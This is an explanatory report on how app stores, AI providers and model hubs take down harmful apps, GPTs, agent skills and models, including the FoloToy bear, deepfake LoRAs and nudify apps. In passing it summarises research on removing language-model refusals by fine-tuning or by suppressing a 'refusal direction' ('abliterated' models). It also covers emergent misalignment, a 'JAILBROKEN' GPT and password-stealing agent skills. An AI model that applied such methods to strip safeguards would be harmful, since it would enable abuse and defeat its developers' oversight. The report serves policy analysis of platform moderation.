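In March 2011, Google learned that more than 50 apps on Android Market, the predecessor of Google Play, contained malware called DroidDream. About 260,000 people had downloaded them, a Google spokesperson said in LinuxInsider's *Google Remote-Detonates Dirty Apps, Promises to Do Better*. The malware could activate only if the user opened the app, and Google didn't know how many people had done so.

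DroidDream used two known flaws to break out of Android's sandbox. It then installed a second app as part of the system, where users couldn't see it or remove it without special permission. Deleting the original app was therefore not enough. Cannings (2011), in *An Update on Android Market Security*, describes Google's response:

1. Google removed the apps from the market, suspended their developers' accounts and contacted law enforcement.
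2. It remotely deleted the apps from affected phones.
3. It installed an update on those phones that undid the malware's changes.
4. It emailed the owners, and promised a second email once the repair was complete.

Google delisted the apps within minutes of its Android team hearing about them on a Tuesday evening, but didn't announce the remote deletion until Saturday. A developer had reportedly been trying to warn Google for more than a week. Google's response was fast only if measured from when the right team found out, so a store also needs a way to get urgent reports to that team.

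*Google Targets Android Malware Using Kill Switch* (Claburn, 2011) reports that Google had used remote deletion once before, on a security researcher's test apps, but never against real malware. Deletion can't recover stolen data. It also didn't stop the attackers from trying again, and Google later removed 26 more apps that contained a variant of the malware, according to eWeek's *Google Removes 26 Apps with DroidDream Light Malware from Android Market*.

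Some commenters on Cannings's post welcomed the clean-up, but others objected that Google could delete something from their phones without asking. One wondered what would happen if an attacker took over the system and marked every app as malicious. A tool that can protect hundreds of thousands of phones at once could also damage them all, so a company needs strict limits on who can use it.

### What Apple removed in 2025

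Apple removed 166,899 apps in 2025, almost 98 percent of them for fraud or for being outdated. It reports far fewer removals for other reasons, including 1,177 for infringing intellectual property, 360 for sexual content and 241 for breaking the rules on user-created content.

The last two categories add up to 601 apps, or 0.4 percent of removals. The number may be low because Apple stops most harmful content during review, or because it rarely looks for such content afterwards. Some harmful apps may also be in the fraud total. For example, an app that hides a deepfake tool behind a language tutor breaks Apple's rules on both deception and content.

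Only 1.6 percent of appeals against removals succeeded that year, but this rate can't show how often Apple removes apps by mistake. Suppose Apple wrongly removed 2,000 apps, developers appealed half of those removals, and Apple recognised its mistake in 40 percent of those appeals. Apple would restore 400 apps, close to the actual 423, and the other 1,600 would stay off the store.

The restoration figure can also overstate mistakes, because Apple restores some apps after their developers fix a real problem. Apple's *App Store annual report on P2B internal complaint-handling system*, which an EU regulation requires, gives reasons for a much smaller set of cases. Businesses filed 48 complaints in the year to July 2025, and Apple reversed its decision in five. In three of the five, the developer had sent information that addressed a violation. In the other two, Apple's own investigation found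 evidence for keeping the account.

Five reversals in 48 cases is about 10 percent, six times the success rate of ordinary appeals. Businesses that use the EU process may have stronger cases, or Apple may examine their complaints more carefully. Sending a random sample of rejected appeals to independent reviewers could help distinguish these explanations.

### How long harmful apps last

Apple's annual report doesn't include how long removed apps had been on the store. For Android, *A Large-scale Temporal Measurement of Android Malicious Apps* (Shen, Vervier and Stringhini, 2021) used records from January 2019 to February 2020, collected from 11.7 million devices whose owners had installed Norton's security software. It used the same test for harmful files as Kotzias and colleagues, so the results include aggressive advertising software as well as malware.

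The researchers estimated a file's time on a store from the first and last installs they observed. They also looked separately at files that had previously appeared on another store:

| Store | Average time for all harmful files | Average time for files that came from another store |
|---|---|---|
| Google Play | 77.6 days | 57.9 days |
| Bazaar | 65.8 days | 63.8 days |
| Samsung | 52.6 days | 23.7 days |
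| Huawei | 30.0 days | 63.5 days |
| Xiaomi | 29.9 days | 10.4 days |
| Oppo | 28.3 days | 10.3 days |

These are minimum times, because a file could have been available before the first observed install and after the last. The method also makes stores with more installs look slower to remove files. If a file is on a store for 60 days and people install it at random times, three observed installs will span 30 days on average, while 20 will span 54. Google Play supplies most Android installs, so its longer average doesn't prove that Google acted more slowly than the other stores.

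The times also measure how long individual files lasted, rather than whole apps. When a developer updates a harmful app, people stop installing the old file, which can look like a removal. On Google Play, the researchers found 1,349 apps whose successive versions belonged to different families of harmful software. These apps lasted 250 days on average, so a harmful app can survive much longer than any one version.

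About 3,500 harmful files moved between stores. One appeared in Oppo's store in August 2019, then in Vivo's, and then on Google Play from September until late January. The researchers saw it on five devices that had installed it from the first two stores and 215 that had installed it from Google Play. Files that moved generally lasted less time in the new store, perhaps because antivirus companies had already learned to recognise them, but in Huawei's store they lasted about twice as long as usual.

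Harmful apps stayed on people's devices for about 20 days after Norton's software detected them (the study's abstract gives 24). Android let the software warn users about the apps but not delete them. People took hours on average to remove two families of malware that locked the screen or displayed fake FBI warnings, but kept a family called datacollector for about 15 days. They seem to remove malware faster when it interferes with using the device than when it runs quietly.

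When people switched phones, Samsung's transfer tool copied about 14,000 harmful app files to 35,557 devices, where they remained for 93 days on average. Delisting an app doesn't prevent this, because the copies no longer come from the store. Phone makers could reduce the problem by checking apps against a current malware list before restoring them.

### Removing custom GPTs and agent skills

Custom GPTs are easy to stop because OpenAI runs them itself. It removed most of the rule-breaking GPTs that Shen and colleagues had reported within two weeks, and kept removing others. The researchers saw no comparable spike in removals during the rest of their eight months of tracking. OpenAI could evidently remove GPTs quickly, but it needed outsiders to find many of them.

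Five builders created new rule-breaking GPTs after OpenAI removed their earlier ones. One of the removed GPTs had "JAILBROKEN" in its name, which advertised that it ignored OpenAI's safeguards. OpenAI removed it around the end of July 2024, and within days its builder created another with the same name minus that word.

There were probably more than five such builders, because the researchers couldn't link accounts that belonged to the same person. They also stopped collecting data about a month after they recorded the mass removal, so they would have missed later attempts. OpenAI is better able to find copies, because it can compare a new GPT's instructions and files with those of GPTs it has removed.

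Agent skills are harder to stop because they run on users' computers. By the time Liu and colleagues submitted their paper, 147 of the 157 malicious skills they had reported were gone, and registries later removed or deindexed the rest. Deindexing only removes a skill from the registry's search results. The files may still be in the public code repository where the registry found them, and installed copies keep working.

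The company that makes the agent could do more, because its software loads the skills. It could keep a list of hashes of known malicious skills and have the agent refuse to load any file that matches. Because any edit changes a file's hash, the agent should also check for other signs, such as a web address that attackers use to collect stolen data. Users also need a warning, because they may have to change stolen passwords even after the agent blocks the skill. Registries that only link to code elsewhere may not know whom to warn.

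### OpenAI's suspension of a toy maker

A company that builds on a model through an API normally includes a secret code, called an API key, with each request. If the provider rejects the key, every product that relies on it loses access to the model at once. Unlike Google with DroidDream, the provider doesn't have to reach the products themselves.

OpenAI used this power against FoloToy, the Singapore company behind a $99 AI teddy bear called Kumma. On 13 November 2025 the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, reported that the bear had discussed sexual topics in detail and told testers where to find dangerous objects such as knives and pills. By the next day, OpenAI had told PIRG it had suspended FoloToy, according to CP24's *Sales of AI-enabled teddy bear suspended* (2025).

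FoloToy paused sales of all its products and began a safety audit. Two weeks after PIRG's report, AFP found the company's Kumma teddy bear on sale again at the same price, with a chatbot from ByteDance's Coze platform (Malay Mail, *Singapore‑based FoloToy’s ‘Kumma’ AI teddy bear back on sale*, 2025). OpenAI could withdraw its own model but had no power over the toy. FoloToy writes in *Building AI Toys for Families* that its toys don't depend on a single model provider by default.

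OpenAI's suspension couldn't fix all of the harmful answers, because some came from another AI company's model. Landymore reports in *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives* that the sexual conversations occurred with GPT-4o, but the bear gave advice on finding knives, pills and matches when testers used a model from Mistral.

*Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids* (Harding, 2025) reports that when PIRG retested the bear, it no longer taught children to light matches or talked about sexual kinks. FoloToy says it tightened its content rules and updated its safeguards. The suspension may have encouraged these changes, but so may the bad publicity, and a different model could also have produced better answers.

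It is less clear whether FoloToy stopped using OpenAI's models. In late November, Landymore found GPT-5.1 listed as an option on FoloToy's website and inferred that OpenAI had restored access, but neither company confirmed this. Futurism later reported that FoloToy still advertised GPT-5.1, although OpenAI told PIRG that FoloToy's access remained revoked. The advertising could be false, or FoloToy could be getting the model through someone else's account.

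OpenAI had similar trouble with a toy rabbit that the Chinese company Alilo advertised as using GPT-4o mini. OpenAI told Harding that it had no direct relationship with Alilo and had seen no API activity from Alilo's web domain. In such a case, OpenAI could buy the toy, say an unusual phrase to it and search incoming requests for that phrase. A match would identify the account that supplied the model.

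A suspended developer might also open another account. PIRG obtained developer access from Google, OpenAI and xAI with "no substantive vetting", according to NBC News' *Many AI toys claim to use chatbots meant for adults and teens*.

### What notice and appeal a cut-off needs

Cutting off a model can hurt people who have done nothing wrong. Harding mentions Moxie, an $800 robot that stopped working when its maker went out of business. Parents had to tell their children that they could no longer talk to it. An AI provider could cause the same loss by suspending a toy maker that has no replacement model.

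A mistaken suspension would be worse still for the tutoring firm described earlier, whose pupils send 200,000 requests a day. Apple took an average of 3.96 days to process its EU complaints in the latest reporting year. If OpenAI took as long to correct the mistake, about 800,000 requests would go unanswered, perhaps just before an exam. Providers should therefore handle appeals faster when people are already using the product than when a developer is waiting to launch one.

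How much notice a provider should give depends on the harm that could happen before the cut-off. If a toy is having sexual conversations with children, the provider should cut off its access immediately and explain afterwards. If a tutoring firm has an unclear privacy policy, a deadline for correcting it is enough. Apple sometimes allows time for corrections too. Between 2020 and 2021, it gave one developer two months to deal with repeated violations and complaints of fraud, then restored the app.

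A provider can also stop part of a product. For example, it might require a toy maker to turn off open conversation but keep recorded stories. This takes longer to arrange than rejecting an API key, so it makes sense only if the remaining features are safe.

When a provider cuts off any access, it should tell the developer which rule the product broke, give enough evidence to find the fault and explain how to regain access. OpenAI didn't disclose the terms of FoloToy's suspension, so parents couldn't tell what FoloToy had to fix or whether OpenAI considered the bear safe again. A provider may need to withhold details that would help an attacker, but it can still publish the general reason and the product's current status.

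Users also need to hear about the cut-off. Google could email the people affected by DroidDream, but a model provider often doesn't know who uses its customers' products. The provider could require developers to notify users and to plan for losing the model, especially if children or patients depend on the product. The plan might include a refund or a simpler version that works without AI.

Developers could also keep a second model provider ready. That protects honest developers from a mistaken suspension, but it also lets a suspended developer carry on, as FoloToy did. Providers could make this harder by telling each other when they suspend someone for serious harm. Most harmful Android files that moved between stores were shorter-lived, which suggests that such warnings could help. But a shared warning could also turn one provider's mistake into a ban everywhere, so providers should let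 the developer appeal before sending one, unless the danger is urgent.

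## Overseeing fine-tuned models on model hubs

OpenAI could suspend FoloToy because the company's teddy bear relied on OpenAI's servers. A downloaded fine-tuned model doesn't need any company's servers, so nobody can cut it off this way. How much oversight is possible depends largely on where the fine-tuning takes place and who holds the weights.

### Fine-tuning on a provider's servers

Some providers fine-tune models for customers without handing over the weights. Suppose the tutoring firm wants a model that gives pupils hints instead of answers:

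1. The firm uploads a few thousand example conversations.
2. The provider screens them for forbidden material and can refuse the job.
3. The provider trains the model on its own machines, then tests whether it still refuses harmful requests.
4. The firm uses the new model through the API, where the provider can monitor requests and withdraw access.

The third step matters more than the second, because data that looks harmless can still damage a model's safeguards. A model refuses harmful requests because its developer trained it to, and further training can undo that. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng et al., 2023) showed that training OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, at a cost of less than $0.20, removed most of its refusals. Training on ordinary, harmless data also weakened the model's safeguards, though less.

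In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 percent of the time to selected questions unrelated to code. A provider that checked the training data only for violent or hateful content would have missed the problem, but a broad test of the finished model could reveal it.

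With open weights, whoever fine-tunes the model controls the first three steps and can skip any of them. The hub receives only the finished file and is often the only outside party that checks the model before other people use it.

Developers can sometimes remove refusals from an open-weight model without new training data. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) showed that refusals in 13 open-weight models depended largely on one pattern of internal activity. Suppressing that pattern stopped most refusals with little effect on the models' other abilities. "Abliterated" models are made this way.

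In July 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with tags such as "abliterated" or "uncensored", according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). These were only about 0.2 percent of its listings, but models of this kind were also trending on the hub. Hugging Face removed one that its uploader had marketed for cyberattacks. The others are harder to judge, because a model that never refuses may help a criminal write malware but may also help a security researcher whose legitimate questions a more cautious model rejects.

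### What file scans check

Hugging Face scans uploaded files for malware because some model files can harm the computer that opens them. Many older model files use pickle, a format for saving data from Python programs. A pickle file can contain instructions that the computer carries out as it loads the file, so an attacker can hide a program among the weights. Scanners look for known malware and suspicious instructions.

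A newer format, safetensors, removes this risk from the weights file. It stores only the numbers and a description of how to arrange them, so loading the file doesn't run any code from it. Users still have to be careful with separate scripts that come with a model.

A clean malware scan and a safe file format don't show how a model will behave. A medical chatbot that recommends dangerous doses can pass every malware check, because the fault is in billions of numbers that nobody can read like a program. Agent skills are easier to inspect, since a reviewer can at least read their instructions.

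### How licences and documentation change

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) studied 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and built family trees from the tags in which uploaders name the model they started from. IBM's Granite 3.1, for example, had 146 descendants over five generations. Many were quantized versions, which store the weights less precisely to save memory.

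A licence sets the legal conditions for using a model, and some licences forbid particular uses. Laufer and colleagues compared licences in 320,065 pairs of a model and its direct descendant, and found that the licence changed in 15 percent of them (about 48,000). Most changes were from restrictive or commercial licences to more permissive ones. Google's Gemma licence, for instance, restricts sexually explicit uses, but when a descendant of a Gemma model had a different licence, it was most often one without this restriction.

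Uploaders generally can't cancel the original developer's conditions by choosing a different label. Some may have ignored the conditions or not read them. Either way, someone who downloads a third-generation model may never learn about a restriction on the original.

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that licences with rules on acceptable use were gaining a larger share of downloads. This seems to conflict with the findings of Laufer and colleagues, but they compared parent models with their descendants, while the 2025 study weighted models by downloads. Popular new models could increasingly come with use restrictions even as the people who modify them drop those restrictions.

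On average, a parent model's card (the page that describes a model and its risks) was also about twice as long as its descendant's. Around 30 percent of descendants had cards containing a phrase such as "automatically generated". A hub therefore often has the least information about the models that have changed most since their original developer tested them.

### Models that imitate real people

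Fine-tuning an image model to imitate a particular person can be quick and inexpensive. Many people fine-tune image models with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small add-on file. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) reports that about 20 photos, 15 minutes and a consumer-grade computer are enough to make a LoRA that imitates a particular person.

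Researchers found 34,439 models on Civitai tagged "Celebrity". Users had downloaded them almost 15 million times, an average of about 433 downloads each. Some of the models imitated people who were hardly famous, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

Hawkins and colleagues also examined variants of two popular families of image models, leaving out those with few downloads:

| | Hugging Face | Civitai |
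|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion variants examined | 3,872 | 7,119 |
| Made to imitate a real person | 11 (0.3%) | 799 (11%) |
| Flux variants examined | 1,286 | 3,072 |
| Made to imitate a real person | 186 (14%) | 1,085 (35%) |

Of the models that imitated real people, 96 percent imitated women. For ethical reasons, the researchers didn't generate any images, so they couldn't measure how many of the models were used to make sexual deepfakes, but many of the models had descriptions or tags that hinted at this use.

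Hugging Face prohibited content published without the consent of the people it represents, a rule that probably covered all of these models. Civitai's rules at the time dealt mainly with the images displayed on its site, so a model could stay up if its sample images were modest. Civitai enforced its ban on photorealistic depictions of minors much better. It reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimised for child sexual abuse material, and the researchers found no models designed to depict minors photorealistically.

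Banning prolific uploaders could have made a large difference. The Celebrity models came from 2,804 accounts, 1,397 of which uploaded only one model each. The other 1,407 accounts therefore supplied 96 percent of the models, an average of about 23 each.

### When the hub also runs the model

Hugging Face distributes files and also hosts Spaces, web pages where visitors can try a model without downloading it. It has the kind of control over Spaces that OpenAI has over custom GPTs, because it can block a request or shut down the page.

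*Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026), a study for the watchdog AI Forensics, examined popular Spaces and used a language model to read the code of those that produced images or video. Only 3 percent of these checked the output for explicit content, and none checked users' requests. The researchers then tested the models behind nine highly ranked image-editing Spaces on an AI-generated picture of a person. Seven removed the person's clothes when asked. Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT refuse such requests, according to *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026).

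To learn what users wanted, Bouchaud and Semenzin set up image-editing Spaces that recorded requests but returned only an error message. In one week they collected 1,081 different requests, and a language model classed 73 percent as sexual. Of the sexual requests, 83 percent were to undress or sexualise a person in the uploaded image, and 6.7 percent targeted a minor.

The researchers call the 73 percent a lower bound because they hadn't advertised the Spaces for sexual use, but it may not be one. A user who got an error may have reworded the request several times, and the researchers deliberately didn't record who sent what, so a few persistent people could account for many of the requests. Even so, the Spaces received about 50 requests for sexual images of minors in a week, which is enough to justify checks on every Space of this kind.

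Hugging Face could add such checks without restricting downloads. It could also scan the sample images that uploaders display on a model's page. The US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026) raised this display feature in a letter questioning the company's protections.

### How three hubs handled difficult cases

Gorwa and Veale (2023), in *Moderating model marketplaces*, argue that models are hard to moderate because they are both content and tools. A hub can judge a model by what its developer intended, how people have used it, or what they could do with it. Intent is usually the easiest to assess, but a dishonest developer can hide it. Judging models by their possible uses could rule out almost any capable model.

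Hugging Face had no policy for deciding whether to restrict access to a model when GPT-4chan appeared in 2022. The YouTuber Yannic Kilcher had fine-tuned an open-weight language model on more than 130 million posts from a 4chan forum known for hate speech. He then let it post there over 30,000 times. Hugging Face's chief executive at first proposed keeping the model online with stronger warnings and no button for trying it in a browser. The company later blocked access completely because staff couldn't find a way to ensure that people would use the model only for research.

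In 2023 Hugging Face removed a model that imitated Xi Jinping's singing voice, citing the licence of an underlying project, which prohibited political activities. Hugging Face later said the rights holder had requested the removal, but Gorwa and Veale couldn't establish whether there had been official pressure. If a hub enforces any condition a developer sets, a licence can become a way to censor satire. GitHub had received similar requests from Chinese authorities in 2021 but apparently didn't remove the material worldwide.

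GitHub has also had to set rules for tools that have both good and bad uses. In 2021 it removed code that demonstrated a flaw in Microsoft's email software, which hackers were already exploiting. Security researchers objected, since they routinely publish such code to study and fix flaws. GitHub then adopted a narrower policy against using its servers to deliver malware during an attack. A model hub could similarly allow models that are good at hacking but ban their use in attacks, though the ban would only cover attacks that run through the hub's own servers.

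DeepNude, a program that undressed women in photos, had a much clearer purpose. Its creator withdrew it in 2019, and GitHub removed copies that others had uploaded. Yet several imitations were still on GitHub in late 2023.

Civitai began in late 2022 with almost no moderation. By 2023 it used software to check uploaded images, and human moderators reviewed new images from models marked as representing a real person. That review depended on uploaders marking their models honestly. Some users responded to the stricter rules by downloading models before Civitai could remove them.

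### How payment companies changed Civitai's rules

Civitai sells Buzz, an online currency that users spend to generate images, so it depends on companies that process card payments. In spring 2025, under pressure from these companies, it banned several kinds of sexual content. It also stopped people from earning money from content that imitated real people, and made that content harder to find, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*.

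This wasn't enough to keep Civitai's card processor, and the site paused card payments from 23 May, as 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* reports. That month it also announced a ban on models designed to imitate real people. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reports that Civitai attributed the ban partly to new laws in the United States and Europe, so pressure from payment companies may not have been the only cause. But within weeks Civitai had gone from hiding such models to banning them, after years in which public criticism had achieved much less.

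Relying on payment companies for this is risky because they can also push a site to remove legal material, and artists and developers may have no useful way to appeal. 404 Media's *Credit Card Companies Are Hurting the Future of Video Games* criticises their pressure on the game store Itch.io for this reason, but acknowledges that people had used the models on Civitai to cause real harm. Payment companies also have little power over a site that doesn't need card payments.

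### Why removed models came back

Civitai gave uploaders a short notice period before it removed the models. Notice is usually fair to developers, but here it also gave users time to organise an archive. By July 2025 they had put more than 5,000 of the banned models on Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. A public search tool helped people find the copies.

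The ban still had some effect. Hawkins and colleagues had counted 34,439 Celebrity models on Civitai, so if 404 Media found most of the copies, only about one in seven reappeared on Hugging Face. Others may have reappeared elsewhere, and anyone who already had a model could keep using it.

Hugging Face acted slowly even after journalists reported specific models to it. One model for making sexual deepfakes of a teenage-looking actress had been available for almost five months, according to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*. Hugging Face removed some of the models that Transformer reported but left others up, and it didn't ban the prolific uploaders.

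Fast removal matters because a hub can't reverse a download. If a model gets 100 downloads a day, removing it after one day leaves about 100 copies, while removing it after five months leaves about 15,000. Hubs could also share hashes of the files they remove. A list of hashes from Civitai would have let Hugging Face automatically block exact copies, though not altered ones.

### What remains after a download

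Someone who installs an Android app from a website bypasses Google's store but not the phone's defences. Play Protect can still scan the app, and Android still confines it to a sandbox and requires it to get permissions. A downloaded model has no such second line of defence, because the computer treats its weights as ordinary data. The four main mechanisms lose different amounts of their force:

- **Review** can inform the person downloading, if the hub has tested the model and published the results. But that person can fine-tune the model again, and nobody has to review the new version.
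- **Sandboxing** still works if the user wants it. A company can run a downloaded model on a machine with no internet access, so that it can't leak files. This protects users from the model, but it doesn't protect anyone else from a user who wants to make deepfakes.
- **Permissions** still work when another company enforces them. If an agent runs on a downloaded model, a mail provider can still limit it to reading messages. No permission controls what the model writes or draws on the user's own computer.
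- **Takedown** stops new downloads from that hub and does nothing to existing copies.

A phone's defences mostly protect its owner from bad developers, but with a deepfake model the threat is often the user, who also controls the computer. Programs that run models could refuse to load files known to be abusive, but a determined user could switch to another program. Open Measures' *4chan Users Are Sharing Tools and Tips for Homebrewing AI Deepfake Porn* describes users learning to make such images privately as the legal risks of sharing them grow.

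### Checks before and around the download

Since recall is impossible, most proposed substitutes act before the download or at another company that the user depends on.

**Gated downloads** require people to identify themselves or accept conditions before downloading a model. Hugging Face lets uploaders ask for contact details and agreement to a licence, and it helped Meta limit Llama 2 to an approved list of email addresses. But Gorwa and Veale found that hubs didn't verify the contact details, so these gates may have little practical effect.

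Even real identity checks work only for small groups. If each recipient has an independent 0.5 percent chance of leaking the weights, the chance of at least one leak is about 10 percent with 20 recipients and over 99 percent with 1,000. Gating therefore suits a dangerous model that a few laboratories need to study, but not a popular one.

**Records of derivation** would help hubs trace a fault. If researchers discovered that Granite 3.1 gave dangerous advice in some situation, Hugging Face could use these records to warn the developers of all 146 descendants. It could also flag any descendant whose licence omits a condition in its parent's licence. The present records depend on uploaders telling the truth. A hub could check them by comparing weights, since a lightly fine-tuned model's weights usually stay close to its parent's. Heavily modified models and mixtures of several models would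 be harder to trace.

**Behavioural tests at upload** would address the gap that malware scans leave. Hugging Face gained about 530,000 models in the first seven months of 2026, or roughly 2,500 a day. If each needed ten minutes on one AI chip, 18 chips running continuously could test them all. Large models need several chips each, so the total would be higher, but a hub could start with models that exceed a certain number of downloads. It would have to test a LoRA together with the base model that people use it with.

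Deciding which models should fail is harder than testing them. A test could easily show that an abliterated model answers harmful requests, but the hub would still need a rule about whether to host it. The hub could start by labelling such models, so that a company looking for a customer service model doesn't choose one without safeguards by accident. Removal is easier to justify for models that make sexual images of a real person without consent. Tests can also miss behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a particular phrase, so a pass should never count as proof of safety.

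**Checks by cloud hosts** can continue after a model is downloaded, because many people run models on rented computers. Civitai's image generator once ran through OctoML, a company that used Amazon's servers. 404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse* reports that OctoML's executives had said some of the images "could be categorized as child pornography". OctoML received users' prompts, so it could block them.

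Such checks should work best for the largest models, because few people can run them at home. A model with a trillion weights needs about 500 gigabytes of memory even at half a byte per weight, more than 20 times the 24 gigabytes that is enough to train a celebrity LoRA. But a host that only rents out machines, and doesn't run the model itself, normally can't see the prompts. Giving it that access would expose every honest customer's private work.

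### When openness is worth the loss of control

People who release open weights give up the ability to correct or withdraw a model, but users benefit. A hospital can analyse patients' records without sending them to an AI company. A tutoring firm can keep a model that suits its pupils after the original developer stops supporting it, and no provider can suspend it by mistake. Researchers can also examine the weights directly, as Arditi and colleagues did to learn how models refuse requests.

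Open models can even help with moderation. The most downloaded model in Laufer and colleagues' data detects explicit images. Advocates also say that openness lets people adapt models to languages that large companies neglect. The evidence for this is more mixed, because Laufer and colleagues found that derived models usually listed fewer languages than the models they were built from and shifted towards English.

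The strength of these benefits depends on the kind of model. Almost none of them require a hub to host a tool for making fake nude images of a particular woman, so removing it does little harm to honest users. A general language model that doesn't refuse requests has more legitimate uses, and banning it would affect researchers as well as criminals. The danger a model adds also depends on what people can already get. An uncensored model that is weaker than dozens already in circulation adds little, but the first open model able to help with a serious new kind of attack could add a great deal.

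The original release is the most important decision. A developer that first offers a model through an API can watch how people misuse it and test what happens when someone fine-tunes away its refusals before publishing the weights. If it publishes the weights first and finds a problem later, it can't recall them. Developers should therefore assume that someone will remove an open-weight model's safeguards, test the model without them, and withhold the weights if that version would be too dangerous to release.

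## What makes a platform enforce its rules

A company that can remove a harmful product may still leave it up. Its decision depends on what enforcement costs, who complains and what the law requires.

### What a store gains and loses

Apple and Google take up to 30 percent of what users spend inside apps, so removing a successful app costs them money. Leaving a harmful app up can cost them more if users lose trust in the store or a regulator fines them.

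Suppose an app brings a store $300,000 in commission, and a scandal over it would cost the store $10 million. The store gains by removing the app if the chance of a scandal is above 3 percent. For an app that brings in $3,000, the threshold is 0.03 percent. A store that cared only about profit would therefore tolerate more risk from popular apps, even though they usually reach more people. Journalists can change the calculation by making the scandal certain.

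The risk of losing trust gives a store less reason to enforce its rules when the people harmed aren't its customers. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *App Store Governance* describes this problem at Shopify, whose store offers merchants over 8,000 apps for their online shops. Some of these apps display false warnings that stock is running out, and others produce fake reviews. The merchants get what they wanted, and the shoppers they deceive don't use the app store. The same problem can arise with apps that create fake nudes, since someone who uses one on a classmate's photo may be satisfied with the app.

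Stores may also compete with the apps they police. Shopify promotes its own free apps over paid ones from other developers. In 2019 Apple removed or restricted several apps that limited children's phone use, a year after it launched its own tool for limiting phone use. Apple said the apps relied on technology that gave their developers too much access to children's devices. The privacy concern was reasonable, but Apple also stood to gain from acting on it.

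AI companies have the same conflict of interest, because the power to cut off a dangerous product also lets them cut off a competitor. In June 2025, amid reports that OpenAI was about to buy the coding tool Windsurf, Anthropic cut most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude at short notice. Anthropic sells its own coding tool.

### Undressing apps in 2026

Apple and Google both prohibited apps that undress people in photos well before 2026. In January of that year, the watchdog Tech Transparency Project searched both stores for words such as "nudify" and "undress." It tested the apps that came up, along with others from a list CNBC had shared, on AI-generated pictures of fictional women. Its report, *Broken Promises*, identified 55 apps on Google Play and 47 on Apple's store that could show a clothed woman naked or in very little clothing. Because 38 were on both stores, there were 64 different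 apps.

The apps had earned $117 million over their lifetimes, so the two companies' share was at most about $35 million. That is very little for Apple and Google, so they probably did not keep the apps for the money. Finding the apps would also have taken little effort, since the watchdog mostly used the stores' own search. More plausibly, nobody at either company had a strong enough reason to look.

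Both companies acted once they had a list of apps. According to the watchdog, Apple removed 27 of the apps and Google removed 31. Apple warned other developers that it would remove their apps unless they fixed them.

In April, the Tech Transparency Project examined how people found such apps. *Dangerous by Design* reports that about 40 percent of the top apps in the results for seven search terms could undress women or show them scantily clad. The stores also suggested search terms that led to more of these apps. Apple sold ads that put one at the top of the results in three searches, and Google displayed a row of ads that included some of the most explicit apps. Both companies therefore earned money from promoting apps that their own rules banned.

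| Watchdog's report | Apps found | Lifetime downloads | Lifetime revenue | Removed soon after contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 47 on Apple, 55 on Google | 705 million | $117 million | 27 by Apple, 31 by Google |
| April | 18 on Apple, 20 on Google | 483 million | $122 million | 15 by Apple, 7 by Google |
| October | 135 across both | 5.5 billion | $3.9 billion | Some by both; no totals given |

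The table doesn't show that the problem grew, because the October search used twice as many terms, including broad ones such as "AI photo editor". The October total also includes apps that could only add bikinis or lingerie, according to EconoTimes' *Teen Test Accounts Reached 135 Sexualized Image Apps on Apple, Google Stores* (2026).

In July, San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sent letters demanding that Apple remove eight apps from its store and Google remove five, according to TechSpot's *San Francisco warns Apple and Google to stop profiting* (2026). California law covers those who knowingly facilitate or recklessly assist the making of nonconsensual sexual deepfakes. Chiu warned of civil penalties and gave the companies 28 days to respond, according to InternetUA's *Apple та Google мають видаляти додатки для оголення зображень людей* (2026), a Ukrainian account of TechCrunch's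 reporting. Apple replied that it had removed three of the apps and was closing their developers' accounts.

By October, both stores had blocked the most embarrassing searches, "nudify", "undress", "deepnude" and "deepfake", but hadn't removed many of the apps those searches had turned up. The Tech Transparency Project could still find undressing apps through broader searches using accounts for a 13-year-old, even with parental controls on. Apps the stores did remove kept working on the test phones, although both companies can disable installed copies.

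Apple announced its rule change of 16 October three days after the watchdog asked it to comment on these findings. Apple had probably started working on the wording before that request, so the earlier reports and San Francisco's letters may have mattered as much. The timing strongly suggests that outside pressure played a part.

Jenna Sherman of the advocacy group UltraViolet Action argues that the rule is only a minimum and that state attorneys general should take legal action against the stores. But *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps* (Sherman, 2026) wrongly describes the $3.9 billion as Apple's and Google's revenue. The apps earned that amount, so the companies' commission was at most about $1.2 billion. Much of that commission probably came from popular editing tools that people mainly use for other things. The conflict of interest is more serious with these tools, because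 a store loses far more commission by banning a popular photo editor than by banning an obscure undressing app.

A store can also require the developer of a popular app to fix the fault. In the study of 155 face-swapping apps that Indicator reported on, 16 refused some of the researchers' attempts to make sexual deepfakes, and up to 30 may have refused them all. Stores could make a working filter a condition of listing and test it after every important update.

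### Whether large developers got easier treatment

The most prominent undressing tool in January was Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. People on Musk's social network X were using it to edit images of women, and in some cases minors, to show them in bikinis or underwear. Three US senators and a coalition of advocacy groups asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their stores, but neither company did. X first limited image generation to paying subscribers, then promised to stop Grok from making such edits.

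Apple had been quicker to remove ICEBlock, an app for reporting sightings of US immigration agents. It removed the app in October 2025, soon after the US attorney general demanded it.

Apple may have privately pressured xAI. According to AiSeek's *Apple Updates App Store Review Guidelines* (2026), an automated summary of news coverage, Apple warned xAI that it would remove Grok and approved an update only after xAI had added safeguards. If so, Apple enforced its rule but let Grok stay available in the meantime.

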